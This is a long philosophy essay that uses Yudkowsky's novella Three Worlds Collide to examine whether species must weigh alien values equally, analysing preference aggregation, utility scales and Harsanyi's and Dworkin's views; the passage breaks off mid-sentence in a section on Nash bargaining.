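# Whether a Species Must Weigh Alien Values Equally with Its Own: Moral Symmetry and Asymmetry

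## The story and three meanings of treating values equally

Symmetrism is the view in moral philosophy that when two intelligent species hold incompatible values, each must treat the other's preferences on equal terms with its own. Asymmetrists say that an agent may, or should, judge and act by its own values even when others hold different ones. Readers took the word "symmetrist" from Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), where an alien applies it in passing to a human crew.

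The question is hard because each species can raise the same objections to the other's values. Suppose humans find some alien practice horrifying. They can point out that the aliens came by their values through an accident of evolution, that alien consciences would approve of the practice whether or not it was right, and that the aliens have no argument for it that would persuade anyone else. The aliens can say all of this about humans. If the humans reply that they will act on their own values anyway, the aliens can reply the same way, and the stronger species gets its way. If the humans yield, they have to explain why they should be the ones to do so. When human societies disagree, they can usually appeal to the large part of their nature that they share. Species that evolved apart may have very little in common to appeal to.

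### The story

In the novella, a human research ship travels by wormhole to observe a nova and finds an alien ship already there. The aliens are crystalline creatures that eat most of their sentient children and consider this the highest good, so the crew names them Babyeaters. Some of the crew want a war to rescue the children. Akon, the ship's commander, refuses to fire on a vessel that has not fired on his.

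A third ship then arrives, carrying the Superhappies, a far more advanced species that has abolished pain among its own members and feels the pain of others as its own. The Superhappies see humanity much as humanity sees the Babyeaters, because humans could free their children from suffering and do not. They propose to alter all three species so that each adopts some of the others' values. Humans would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and the Babyeaters would eat only children that are not yet conscious. The Superhappies would also change themselves as compensation. If the Babyeaters refused, the Superhappies would use force on them.

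Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity submits and the Superhappies transform it. In the other, the crew blows up the star of an inhabited system, killing fifteen billion people, to cut off the Superhappies' route to the rest of humankind.

The novella came out in eight parts on the blog Overcoming Bias. The first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, appeared on 30 January 2009, and the fifth, *Three Worlds Decide*, on 3 February. In the discussion under the fifth part, Yudkowsky told readers that the second ending would become the "True" one only if somebody worked out the alternative solution for themselves. He said he wrote the novella to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what morality is without appealing to anything outside nature. He later described it as "widely popular and widely criticized".

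In a comment on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, Carl argued that evolution would be unlikely to produce such aliens, because parents who fed their own young separately would do better than parents who pooled their young and ate the surplus. Yudkowsky replied that he had needed baby-eating aliens and had worked backwards to a plausible history for them. Carl's objection would matter a great deal if the story were a forecast of alien life. It matters less for testing a principle, because a rule that claims to bind any two species must give a tolerable answer for improbable species too.

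### Preferences, utilities and moral patients

Someone who prefers one outcome to another ranks it higher, and chooses it when both are available and nothing else is at stake. Some preferences are for means and others are for ends, and the conflict in the story depends on that difference. A reader of the first part remarked that the Babyeaters do not eat their children for the good of the group. The benefit to the group explains how their ancestors acquired the value, but the living Babyeaters value the eating itself. Humans could have resolved the conflict by telling them about better contraception if they had wanted only a stable population, but contraception would not satisfy them because they want to eat their children for its own sake.

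A utility function u represents an agent's preferences as numbers, with u(x) greater than u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. The numbers can also express strength of preference if they are based on which gambles the agent would accept. For example, whether an agent would give up a guaranteed y for an even chance of x or z gives some information about how far apart the three utilities are. Choices of this kind determine the numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. But one agent's choices don't determine how large its unit is compared with another agent's.

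A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters morally, whatever its own values are. A newborn child is a moral patient although it has no opinions about ethics. Someone can deny that the adult Babyeaters' values deserve any weight and still think that their children's pain matters, as most of the human crew do. One reader of the fifth part asked why humans should care about "some crystalline beasts" at all, given that nobody wants to modify lions to eat vegetables. That question challenges whether the children are moral patients, which is a separate issue from whether their parents' values deserve weight.

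External preferences are preferences about how others live or what happens to them. A human who wants to keep her own capacity for grief has a preference about her own life, while the Superhappies' wish for her to lose it is external. A Babyeater parent's wish to eat a child is also external, because it concerns what happens to the child. Most of the preferences the three species fight over are external, so a theory that counts them will give very different verdicts from one that leaves them out.

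### Equal weight, equal standing, equal rule

The phrase "on equal terms" can mean at least three things. Equal weight is a method of deciding in which an agent counts everyone's preferences the same. Equal standing is the claim that no species' values are more correct than another's. Equal rule is a constraint on conduct under which an agent may do to others only what it would accept from them if their positions were reversed.

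Someone can keep to equal rule while rejecting equal standing. Anna, a vegetarian, shares a kitchen with two people who eat meat. She thinks that eating meat is wrong and that her flatmates are mistaken about it. But she leaves their chicken in the fridge, because she would not accept them throwing out her food based on their convictions.

Anna does not follow equal weight either. Suppose both flatmates would like her to cook a roast on her evening. Each would gain 3 units of utility and Anna would lose 4, so the total is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, and under equal weight she should cook the roast. She makes lentils instead. Equal weight also requires putting different minds on a common scale. If Anna's utility were measured in units half as large, her loss would be 8 and the total would be −2, which would reverse the advice although nobody's preferences had changed. One can make a rough guess at the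 right scale for flatmates from their faces and behaviour, but there is much less to go on when comparing a human with a crystal. An equal weigher must also decide whether to count individuals or species, and the two methods will give different answers whenever one species greatly outnumbers the other.

Equal rule leaves unclear what "if the positions were reversed" means. Suppose a man who loves surprise parties throws one for a shy friend. In the friend's place, he would welcome the party if he kept his own tastes, but hate it if he also had the friend's tastes. The choice between these readings matters more when two species differ more, and people who invoke the rule often don't say which they mean.

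Anna's case shows that someone can follow equal rule without equal weight or equal standing. Someone can also give equal weight without the other two. Imagine a town council that surveys every resident, adds up the answers and puts the rubbish tip beside the street with the fewest houses. The councillors gave each resident the same weight, but none of them would accept the tip if they lived on that street, so they have broken equal rule. (A councillor who would accept it satisfies both equal weight and equal rule, and a consistent utilitarian claims to be such a person.) The councillors don't believe in equal standing either, because they think that counting everybody the same is the correct way to settle such things and that a resident who cares only about her own family is wrong.

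Symmetrism contains a tension. Anyone who says that every species *must* give the others' values equal weight is asserting a value and claiming that it binds species that do not share it. Someone who believes in equal standing cannot make that claim, except as a report of her own values.

Equal standing can exist without any restraint or concern. Wei Dai's essay *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* includes the possibility that no facts determine what a rational agent should want. People can only reflect until they make up their minds, in a way that depends on their own psychology. On this view, each person can still reasonably call the preferences that survive reflection "morality." A human who accepts it can grant that her values are no more correct than a Babyeater's and still be moved by her own values to save the children. That concession does not require her to weigh the Babyeaters'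 wishes alongside her own, or to refrain from doing to them what she would resent if they did it to her.

Some people are moral anti-realists, meaning they deny that there are moral facts independent of anybody's attitudes, and still take a side on whose values should prevail. Steven Byrnes calls himself a moral anti-realist in the full title of his post *Response to nostalgebraist*, which disputes another blogger's view of how to feel about AI ruling a distant posthuman future.

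### Relativism, tolerance and impartiality

Arguments about aliens easily turn into arguments about moral relativism, the view that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a culture's or a species'. Under the novelist Peter Watts's blog post on the story, *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a reader asked whose moral perspective was right, or whether no value system was superior to any other, and then said the Babyeaters' views "were simply wrong". The reader's question is about equal standing, that is, whether any value system is more correct than another. Relativists accept equal standing, at least if "more correct" means correct from no standpoint in particular, and so do people who think that all moral judgements are false. Accepting it does not settle what a human crew should do. A relativist may act wholeheartedly on the human standard, because her judgements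 are true relative to that standard. People often move from "all values are relative" to "so we must respect theirs", but this requires a duty of respect that holds for everyone, which relativism does not supply.

Tolerance means leaving alone what one disapproves of, so Anna is tolerant and a flatmate who has no view about meat is not. Applying equal rule often leads to tolerance. Applying equal weight may lead to the opposite, because external preferences are counted along with the rest. If enough people detest a harmless private habit strongly enough, their distaste can outweigh the pleasure of the few who practise it. The Superhappies are a larger example. They offer to change themselves for the sake of the other two species, which is more than most tolerant people would do, but they refuse to leave anyone alone.

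Impartiality between individuals is closer to symmetrism and easier to confuse with it. An impartial agent cares equally about each individual's welfare, whoever or whatever the individual is. This can have drastic results. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), by Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, reviews three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. It argues that all three endorse general principles that invite a radical demotion of human interests, but play this down and propose fairly conservative measures. Symmetrism differs from impartiality because it is about values rather than welfare. Somebody who cares equally about every individual will count a Babyeater child's agony in full, and may therefore override the values of the adults who cause it. A symmetrist who gives weight to those values needs something to weigh against them before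 overriding them.

A person can reject symmetrism without being selfish. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant says he might pay five dollars to have the preferences of all fish satisfied, but not if the same money could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn "the meaning of friendship". He is willing to help the fish, but on terms set by his own values. Most asymmetrists hold roughly this kind of view, though they disagree about how much the other party's wishes should shape the help.

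### Two objections to symmetrism

Critics raise two objections to symmetrism. The first is that it leads to paralysis. If an agent has to treat another's preferences just as it treats its own, then when the two conflict it seems to have as much reason to prevent an outcome as to bring it about. Adding more species worsens the problem, since for almost any act we can imagine a mind that would abhor it. A slightly different version of the objection, aimed at equal standing, is that an agent that thinks its values are no more correct than their opposites seems to have lost its grounds for acting on them.

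The other objection is that symmetrism requires people to accept harmful practices. Under equal weight, a large enough population of contented Babyeaters might outvote both their victims and the humans who want to help. Equal standing appears to take away the right to call the eating wrong. Equal rule appears to forbid a rescue, because humans would not let aliens take human children away for their own good. The paralysis objection is that symmetrism gives no answer, whereas this one is that it gives a bad answer. In practice the result can be the same, because a crew that cannot decide leaves the children where they are.

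## The Babyeaters: whether equal treatment permits a harmful practice

The Babyeaters first ate their children because they could not feed them all. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's xenopsychologist reconstructs this history from an archive that the aliens transmit. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season and were about as clever as chimpanzees when they began farming crystals for food. Adults formed tribes to guard their crystal and kept all the tribe's young in one pen. Each parent gained by adding more young to the pen, since more of the survivors would then be its own, but no tribe could grow enough crystal to feed them all. Tribes that reduced the number of young in the pen raised more offspring in the end.

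A parent could still cheat by hiding a child or by going easy on its own young. The tribes dealt with merciful parents as human tribes deal with traitors. This became the species' first great group norm, and the emotions that enforced it later served for honour, friendship and loyalty as well. As a result, the Babyeater word for "good" literally means eating children, and the word for "wrong" is the same symbol as "mercy". (Whether such a word really translates the human one is a separate dispute.)

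The Babyeaters kept eating their children after the shortage ended. A parent might spawn a hundred children, of whom one survives. With their later technology, the Babyeaters could have altered themselves to have a single child, but they chose not to. The victims can talk, and they protest and scream. Their parents love them and regard overcoming that love as the essential part of the sacrifice.

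The children do not share the adults' view of the practice. Any child that went willingly would have left no descendants, so evolution favoured the ones that ran. They also lack the adult emotions, including the urge to destroy anyone who breaks the group's rules. Until those emotions develop, they play and try out new ideas much as human children do.

### The quarrel at the table

The second part of *Three Worlds Collide* opens with the crew arguing about what to do. The Lady Sensory, who runs the ship's sensors, asks what peace would mean for the children. When the Master of Fandom, the crew's expert on fiction, starts to say that one can't impose human standards on the aliens, she slaps him. He then suggests that the children may want to die this way, and the xenopsychologist tells him that they run from their parents. The Lady Sensory asks whether the Babyeaters would be right to eat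 human children just because their species wanted to. The ship's pilot says no, and agrees that it makes no difference whose children they are.

If a species' wish to eat human children would not justify eating them, a defender of the Babyeaters' practice has to explain why a child's claim not to be eaten is weaker when the child belongs to the same species as the adult eating it.

The pilot wants to destroy the alien ship, go home and come back with an army. He says the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children every year as they have adults. The Master asks what will happen when the rescued children grow up. The pilot suggests altering their genes so that they bear one child at a time. The xenopsychologist answers that they would loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies, and that killing them would be kinder. Then the engineer reports that an eaten child's brain, which is made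 of hard crystal, lasts about a month inside the adult's body, probably in great pain.

Akon still refuses to fire, because the Babyeaters have left their ship unshielded and have not attacked, even though they now know that humans don't eat their young. He sees the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack than if neither does. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] War and/or Peace (2/8)* later introduced the chapter in the same terms. The Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, stops the pilot for another reason: the pilot has declared a crusade without saying what he would put in place of the practice. Neither man gives any weight to the Babyeaters' wish to eat children, and Akon gives them credit only for not shooting.

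The Babyeaters then send a long poetic message urging humans to eat their own children, using arguments they consider universal. They argue, for example, that producing many young and culling most of them speeds up evolution, and that every species wants to survive. Nobody on the ship is persuaded. The xenopsychologist points out that the Babyeaters ate their young for millions of years before they knew what evolution was. Akon has thought of writing a message urging the Babyeaters to stop, but he doesn't expect it would persuade them either.

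Weighing both species' values equally offers a way out of such a deadlock, because neither side has to persuade the other and the decision depends on adding up what everyone wants. Critics object that humans who do this will have to tolerate the practice, since nearly every adult Babyeater wants above all else for it to continue.

### Counting the preferences

Take a single family first. Let c be the strength of one child's wish to live and p the strength of the parent's wish to eat the children. If each individual counts the same, rescue is better whenever

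99c > p.

The parent's preference therefore has to be at least 99 times as strong as a child's to stand in the way. (Babyeaters build their young in pairs. If both parents count, each needs a preference 49.5 times as strong.)

Whether a parent could want anything that much depends on how we compare desires across minds. One way is to give each mind the same range, from 0 for the worst outcome it can conceive to 1 for the best. A wish to go on living, and to avoid a month of dying, must take up most of a child's range, so the children's side comes to nearly 99 and the parent's side can't exceed 1. The story gives no support for a scale on which adults want things more intensely than children do, and it mentions that the children have full-sized brains.

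So in the simplest count, equal weight requires the humans to rescue the children, even without an appeal to human ethics, because the 99 who want to live are Babyeaters too. A reader of *In Praise of Baby-Eating* complained that the discussion had mostly been about the morality of the 1 per cent who survive, though the other 99 per cent also had a perspective. Giving each species one vote would repeat that mistake, since the adults would vote on the children's behalf.

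The sum changes when it includes the neighbours' external preferences, since every adult Babyeater wants every other family to do its duty. Suppose there are N adults, and each one outside the family cares about this family's conduct with strength e. Now rescue is better only if

99c > p + (N − 1)e.

If c and p both equal 1, e is one thousandth, and there are a billion adults, the left side is still 99 and the right side is about 1,000,001, larger by roughly ten thousand to one. In a population that large, the right side would outweigh the left even if each neighbour cared only around one ten-millionth as much as a child cares about living.

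Humans also have external preferences. If two billion of them want this family's children saved, each with a strength of one thousandth, they add two million to the left side, and the comparison favors rescue again. But then the children's fate depends on which species is more numerous, and it seems that it shouldn't.

The neighbours in this example are odd because they add up their concern for each family, which few minds do. An adult who cares about the practice in each of a billion families one thousandth as much as a child cares about its own life cares, in total, a million times as much as the child. Someone who would pay ten pounds to save a seabird from an oil slick would not usually pay ten million to save a million seabirds.

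Suppose instead that each adult has one overall wish, of strength T, for the practice to continue for another year. By the pilot's figure, the Babyeaters eat ten children a year for every adult, so T must exceed 10 for the adults to outweigh the children, which is impossible on the scale from 0 to 1. A larger population makes no difference, because it also means more victims.

Equal weight therefore doesn't permit the Babyeaters' practice, unless they are fanatics who treat each winnowing as a separate good and the scale sets no limit on their total. But it can permit other harmful practices. Suppose a species eats one child a year for every hundred adults. If each adult wants the practice even slightly more than one hundredth as much as the child wants to live, the sum favours eating the child. A gladiatorial show with a large enough crowd could be justified in the same way.

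### Leaving some preferences out

Philosophers first encountered this problem among humans, and they usually respond by filtering preferences before adding them up. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill among the members of one moral community. He still counted a spiteful person as a member of that community, but excluded that person's spiteful preferences.

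Harsanyi's test may not rule out the Babyeaters' preference. In the discussion under *The Super Happy People*, the novella's third part, one reader suggested that the Babyeaters dislike suffering as humans do and would avoid causing it elsewhere, but think that failing to eat their young would be far worse. If so, they bear their children no malice, and their preference passes the test.

He could widen the test, but if "antisocial" means contrary to what holds a society together, then the merciful parent is the antisocial one among Babyeaters. If it means harmful to others, the symmetrist can measure harm by what the victims want, without consulting human values. But then the test excludes any wish that frustrates someone else's, including the wish to stop the parents and the wish to win a job that another applicant wants. Deciding which frustrations matter requires a moral judgement, and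 each species will make it differently.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin filtered out external preferences. BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short account of the problem, takes the argument from his *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Dworkin thought that people's right to equal consideration and respect covers only their personal preferences, those about what they themselves do or get, and that including the external ones amounts to double counting. His example was a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim back the pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer has his own preference behind him and his admirers' preferences too. (A critic can reply that nobody has voted twice, since the admirer and the swimmer each have one preference.)

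Dworkin's filter excludes the preferences of the billion neighbours and the two billion humans. It also excludes the parent's wish about what happens to the child, which leaves 99 against nothing. A parent might protest that the sacrifice is the central act of its own life and so counts as personal. Dworkin himself thought that personal and external preferences are sometimes impossible to separate, and Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem. Granting the parent's point only brings the family back to 99 against 1. The greater danger is that all the neighbours could make the same argument by saying that they want to live among honourable people.

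A symmetrist may not be able to adopt Dworkin's filter without bringing in human values. The filter is formally neutral, and it excludes the Lady Sensory's horror as well as the Babyeaters' zeal. But it excludes more of what the Babyeaters value than of what humans value, because nearly everything the Babyeaters call good concerns what happens to others, and punishing those who fail to punish is central to their way of life. They would also reject the right on which Dworkin bases the filter.

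The symmetrist may answer that equal weight was already a value the Babyeaters don't hold, and that the filter follows from it. Dworkin argued this way about a Nazi who wants the preferences of Jews to count for less. A procedure that counts everyone equally can't give weight to a demand that it stop doing so. But the Babyeater parent makes no such demand. It can accept that the child's wish to live counts in full and still want to eat the child. Consistency is enough to exclude the Nazi's preference, but excluding the parent's requires a further premise, roughly that each creature's life is its own. Most human adults accept that premise, and the Babyeater children, who run from being eaten, act as if they do too.

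So the filter brings in a value that one side holds and the other rejects. This defeats the position of a symmetrist who also wanted equal standing and offered the filter as neutral between the two species, but it is a weaker objection to one who claimed only that individuals should count the same.

One could also drop preferences and count welfare, which favours rescue as well, but that is impartiality between individuals and no longer symmetrism.

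### Survivors who approve

An adult Babyeater could give another answer to the count: everyone who survives the winnowing comes to approve of it. Human parents reason similarly when they vaccinate a four-year-old who fights the needle. She is glad of the vaccination later, and her parents were right to overrule her. Perhaps a Babyeater child's wish to live is also immature, and the child would have given it up had it survived.

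But unlike the eaten child, the vaccinated child is still alive to benefit. The survivors who approve of the practice lived through it against odds of a hundred to one, and much of their approval is also about what happened to the others. Their unanimity is weak evidence too, since the Babyeaters execute heretics.

The adult can fall back on claiming that each eaten child *would* have approved if it had lived. This is probably true, but it would be equally true of almost any practice in a society that reliably raises its children to support whatever it does, so it can't be used to distinguish good practices from bad ones.

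A symmetrist can't just dismiss later approval, because humans use it to justify giving children injections and sending them to school. Under one rule that would treat both species alike, later approval counts only when the individual who was overruled lives to benefit. Some people want a stricter rule. In a comment on *The Super Happy People*, a reader named Aleksei argued that the advanced aliens should be free to invite human infants to leave their parents for a happier life. He expected every infant to accept, and thought that humans who disliked this should produce children with different preferences.

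His last suggestion points to a weakness in any view that counts preferences. Another reader proposed altering the Babyeaters so that their children want to be eaten, or don't suffer from it. If the children wanted it, all hundred members of the family would favor the practice, and weighing their preferences equally would give no reason to object. The Superhappies' remedy, letting parents eat only children that are not yet conscious, avoids this problem because there would be no victim whose wishes had to be changed.

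### Whether relativism requires tolerance

In his unfinished sentence, the Master of Fandom appeals to equal standing. He seems to think that if human standards are only human, humans have no business applying them to anyone else. The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked this line of thought in *Morality* (1972), where he called it the anthropologist's heresy. On his account, people who hold this view start from the premise that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", which they take to mean, roughly, that a practice helps that society to function. They conclude that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

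Williams's objection is that the conclusion is supposed to bind every society, whatever its own standards, and so uses "wrong" in a sense that the first step ruled out. If the relativist returns to the permitted sense, "wrong" means "wrong for humans", and the crew has to ask whether interfering is wrong by human standards. The Lady Sensory's standards are human, and they call for a rescue. Babyeater standards may be no more tolerant, since in some of their rarer science fiction the heroes have to exterminate monsters who don't eat their children.

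The second step sounds like a factual claim about what keeps a society going. Read that way, it no longer supports the Babyeaters, who could now limit their births and survive without the winnowing. The step could instead mean that a society without the winnowing would no longer be Babyeater society. But as Williams noticed, if a society's values are part of what defines it, then it is trivially true that the society must keep them to survive, and that gives nobody a reason to protect them.

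He also discussed the Spanish soldiers under Cortés who were horrified by human sacrifice in Mexico. Williams thought it absurd to call their reaction merely parochial. It showed that they saw the victims as human beings, which their own conduct did not always show. The crew's horror is similar, since it comes from seeing small crystalline creatures as children. However, the comparison reflects badly on the pilot's plan, because the Spanish went on to conquer Mexico. Williams's argument removes one bad reason for leaving others alone, but he did not offer it as a reason to invade them.

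### The case for leaving the Babyeaters alone

Many readers wanted the humans not to intervene, and their better arguments don't depend on relativism. One is that the crew may have misunderstood. The translation program reported only 70 per cent confidence, and it produced "babies" where "preteens" would have been closer. A commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* doubted that anyone could know what a crystal feels, and noted that even humans seek out pain for pleasure or religious insight. Peter Watts, whose blog it was, argued more carefully that observers shouldn't take their own baseline as universal, because how bad a hardship is depends on what the sufferer is used to. Two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall for a starving man but a calamity for Bill Gates.

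Watts is right about the baseline, but as another reader replied to him, that is a reason to look at the victims' experience instead of one's own revulsion. The holos show, without any translation, that the children run and scream. The possibility of error justifies waiting and learning more, though less so as the evidence comes in. But if the crew has understood correctly, nearly as many children die in each month of delay as there are adult Babyeaters.

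War is a more serious worry. In a comment on *The Super Happy People*, a reader who opposed fighting doubted that humans could win without exterminating the Babyeaters, and noted that countries, with good reason, don't normally go to war over female circumcision in Africa. The story's numbers support his position less than the analogy does. If the Babyeaters eat ten children a year per adult, the practice kills as many Babyeaters in about five weeks as a war that killed every adult.

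That figure makes the toll of war look small only if the killing ends there, and it might not. Without a change to their biology, a rescued brood of a hundred children would grow into a hundred adults, who could each spawn a hundred more, making ten thousand in the next generation. The humans would have to control the reproduction of an entire species indefinitely, against the deepest wishes of its members. The Confessor was right to ask the pilot what he would do after the war, and nobody on the ship has an answer.

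The same reader asked how humans would want a stronger species with different values to treat them. His question holds every species to the same rule, which would forbid a general policy of correcting weaker species. It doesn't obviously forbid a rescue, because humans might accept a narrower policy that lets outsiders step in when the victims themselves are trying to escape. Anyone who accepts that policy must also let outsiders apply it to human families, and some people will reject it for that reason.

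In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a people should run its own affairs, and he opposed a campaign to stamp out polygamy among the Mormons. But he thought outsiders should keep away only so long as the sufferers don't ask for help and anyone who is dissatisfied is free to leave. Neither condition holds for the Babyeater children, since they beg for their lives and their parents catch them when they run.

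Some readers argued on more practical grounds that a species that rushes to suppress whatever it abhors will soon be fighting itself, because customs diverge in any large society. One of Watts's commenters would have gone home, marked the region as dangerous on the star map and let nobody in. Such a quarantine would keep the peace, but the Babyeaters would go on eating their children.

None of these arguments gives any weight to the Babyeaters' wish to eat children. Someone who thinks the Babyeaters' values are worthless can accept them all and still choose not to intervene, so the readers who wanted to leave the Babyeaters alone need not be symmetrists. Their strongest reason, the harm a rescue would do, also applies only to a species whose best means of rescue is war, and the Superhappies, who arrive at the end of the same chapter, have a better one.

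## The Superhappies: a plan to blend three species' values

The Superhappies' biotechnology can change the age at which a child becomes conscious, so they could rescue the Babyeaters' children without policing a conquered species forever. They also want to change the humans, and in return they offer to change themselves. This plan is the closest the novella comes to a worked-out method of treating several species' values equally.

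### The origin of the word "symmetrist"

In the third part, the Superhappies' spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd, asks Akon why he has not disabled the Babyeater ship, since he has the means and his purpose now opposes the Babyeaters'. He answers that the Babyeaters did not disable his ship. She replies, "You are symmetrists, then." Akon does not respond to the word, which comes from version 2 of the program that translates the Superhappies' culture into human terms. The Superhappies switch to version 3 a moment later.

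The Lady 3rd calls the humans symmetrists, and the only evidence she mentions is that Akon held his fire. This fits a rule that applies equally to both sides, since he refuses to do to the Babyeaters what they refrained from doing to him. It would also fit a narrower policy of never shooting first. It gives her no reason to think that he weighs the Babyeaters' values equally with his own or considers them equally correct, and that broader sense of the word comes from readers. One reader complained that the humans aren't really symmetrists because Akon was only following the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, but the Lady 3rd may have meant no more than that.

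The Lady 3rd does appeal to the humans' "symmetry" when she asks them to end their suffering, which the Superhappies feel as pain. Akon objects that humans have chosen to live this way. "That matters less to our values than to yours," she replies, and adds that human children have chosen nothing, since a child in pain only wants it to stop. Someone committed to weighing values equally would have to count the adults' wish to stay as they are, even if she cared little about choice herself. Two chapters later, the Lady 3rd offers to compensate the humans for giving it up.

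### What each species gives and gets

The Lady 3rd proposes to "combine and compromise the utility functions" of the three species until they all satisfice, meaning that each settles for an outcome that is good enough instead of holding out for the best. She also promises compensation for every change that one species demands of another.

| | Gives up | Takes on | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who become conscious only after the winnowing | Two more species that eat their infants |
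| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Extra infants, most of whom they eat before consciousness | Superhappy art and humour; the Superhappies' form of love, in which partners share each other's thoughts |
| Superhappies | Some of the simplicity of their pleasures | Extra infants, most of whom they eat before consciousness; a sense of humour | Neighbours who no longer suffer and with whom they can mate |

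The Babyeaters' children would still run from their parents, scream and make simple spoken objections, but without any awareness. The Superhappies would learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures only if this didn't significantly reduce their total pleasure. They would also learn to joke, but not to lie. The Lady 3rd expects to have to use force on the Babyeaters.

Akon's crew freezes when the Superhappy speaker says that humans would eat infants, but this part of the plan follows from the promise of compensation. The Babyeaters are losing the thing they value most, so the other two species owe them something. The Babyeaters want other species to eat their own young, and had just spent a whole message trying to persuade humans to do it. Human families would therefore compensate them by eating infants. The infants can't be conscious, because the other two species would then be creating the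 suffering they set out to end. Eating them at almost the last stage before consciousness is as close as anyone can come to the Babyeaters' practice without a victim.

The Babyeaters might not value what the plan offers them in return. They admire a parent who overcomes its love for a child that begs to live, but under the plan the child would beg without being conscious or wanting anything. A parent who knew this could feel that overcoming its love was no real achievement.

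### Adding up utility functions

To merge three utility functions, one gives each of them a weight and adds:

W(x) = b·u_B(x) + h·u_H(x) + s·u_S(x)

Here u_B(x), u_H(x) and u_S(x) are the utilities of an outcome x for the Babyeaters, the humans and the Superhappies, and b, h and s are the weights. After the merger, all three species try to bring about whichever outcome has the highest W. If each species gets equal weight, b, h and s all equal 1.

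The LessWrong post *Babyeater's Dilemma* gives an example that helps explain why a species might agree to blend its values with those of others. A civilisation can have any of ten utility functions. The strategy that best suits its own function scores 10 by that function and 1 by each of the others, while a compromise strategy scores 3 by all ten. Suppose there is one civilisation of each kind, and each cares as much about what happens in the other nine territories as in its own. If they all follow their own best strategies, each gets 10 + 9 × 1 = 19. If they all compromise, each gets 10 × 3 = 30. But a civilisation that followed its own best strategy while the other nine compromised would get 10 + 9 × 3 = 37, so each has a motive to cheat. Merging their values therefore has an advantage over only agreeing on how to behave, because a civilisation that had really come to want the compromise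 would gain nothing by abandoning it.

The disadvantage is that success becomes hard to measure. A human who had undergone the Superhappies' procedure would be glad of it, but so would a human they had altered in almost any other way, provided they also altered her opinion of the change. A fair comparison has to use the values each species holds before it is changed. The Lady 3rd seems to accept this, since she describes the compensation as giving her civilisation greater utility in the other species' eyes.

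Harsanyi, the economist who wanted to exclude malicious preferences, proved in 1955 that any merger of the parties' values must be a weighted sum if it meets a few modest conditions. Each party, and the group as a whole, must value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results. If every party is indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too.

The reasoning is short. By the last assumption, the group's score for an option can depend only on the parties' scores for it. Now toss a fair coin to decide between two options. Each party's score for the coin toss lies halfway between its scores for the two options, and so does the group's. The same goes for any other odds. The only group scores that always behave like this are a constant plus some multiple of each party's score. (The multiples are positive if the group also favours whatever one party prefers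 and no other party opposes.)

Not everyone accepts the assumption about the group. Suppose two species have equally good claims to a planet. Giving it to the first species and tossing a coin for it produce the same sum, but the coin toss seems fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind against Harsanyi in 1967.

Accepting the theorem does not settle how much weight each species should get. A merger that gave the Superhappies a thousand times as much weight as the humans would still satisfy every condition of the theorem.

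### An example with three options

Suppose the three species can leave everything as it is, adopt the Superhappies' plan, or change only the Babyeater children, so that they become conscious after the winnowing. The utilities in this table are invented.

| | Babyeaters | Humans | Superhappies | Sum | Sum with the Babyeaters' scale tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 32 |
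| The Superhappies' plan | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Change only the Babyeater children | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 | 21 |

The humans do badly under the status quo because they now know about the children, and only a little better under the plan because they lose so much of themselves. The Babyeaters prefer the plan to the narrower change because it at least compensates them.

With equal weights, changing only the children has a higher sum here than the plan, 17 against 15. If the other two weights stay at 1, the plan wins only if the Superhappies' weight is greater than 2. So someone could accept equal weight and still reject the plan, and the Superhappies would need a further argument to show that equal treatment leads to their terms.

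However, as in Anna's kitchen, changing the units can reverse the ranking. Tripling the Babyeaters' scale turns their 10, 4 and 2 into 30, 12 and 6. The status quo then comes first with 32, and the three options rank in the opposite order.

One could again try to settle the units with a scale from 0 to 1, this time running from the worst option on the list to the best. The sums are then 1, 1.39 and 1.75, and changing only the children still wins. But the plan wins if human extinction is added to the list, at −40 on the human scale, and the other two species rank it between their own best and worst options. The human scores for the original three options then all rise to between 0.86 and 1, because the differences among them are small compared with the gap between them and extinction. The sums become 1.86, 2.13 and 1.75. The humans lose most of their influence over the decision because they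 dread something that nobody proposed.

A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide*, a later discussion of the chapter, suggested that Akon should have asked for the Superhappies' way of sharing thoughts before negotiating. This might help in finding a common unit, since someone who had felt both a human's grief and a Superhappy's distress at it could compare them better. But sharing feelings could also change the preferences being compared, and it might not end the Babyeaters' winnowing, as humans would hope. The same participant thought that Babyeaters who felt their children's pain would soon stop, but another replied that they already want it to hurt.

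A more basic fault, which the Superhappies' method shares, is that the adults again speak for their children. The Babyeaters' score of 10 is the adults' alone, and the children who are eaten count only through the other two species' sympathy for them.

### Bargaining and the disagreement point

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different method in 1950, which doesn't require a common scale. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if negotiations fail. Call these utilities d_B, d_H and d_S. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the parties choose the one that makes this product as large as possible:

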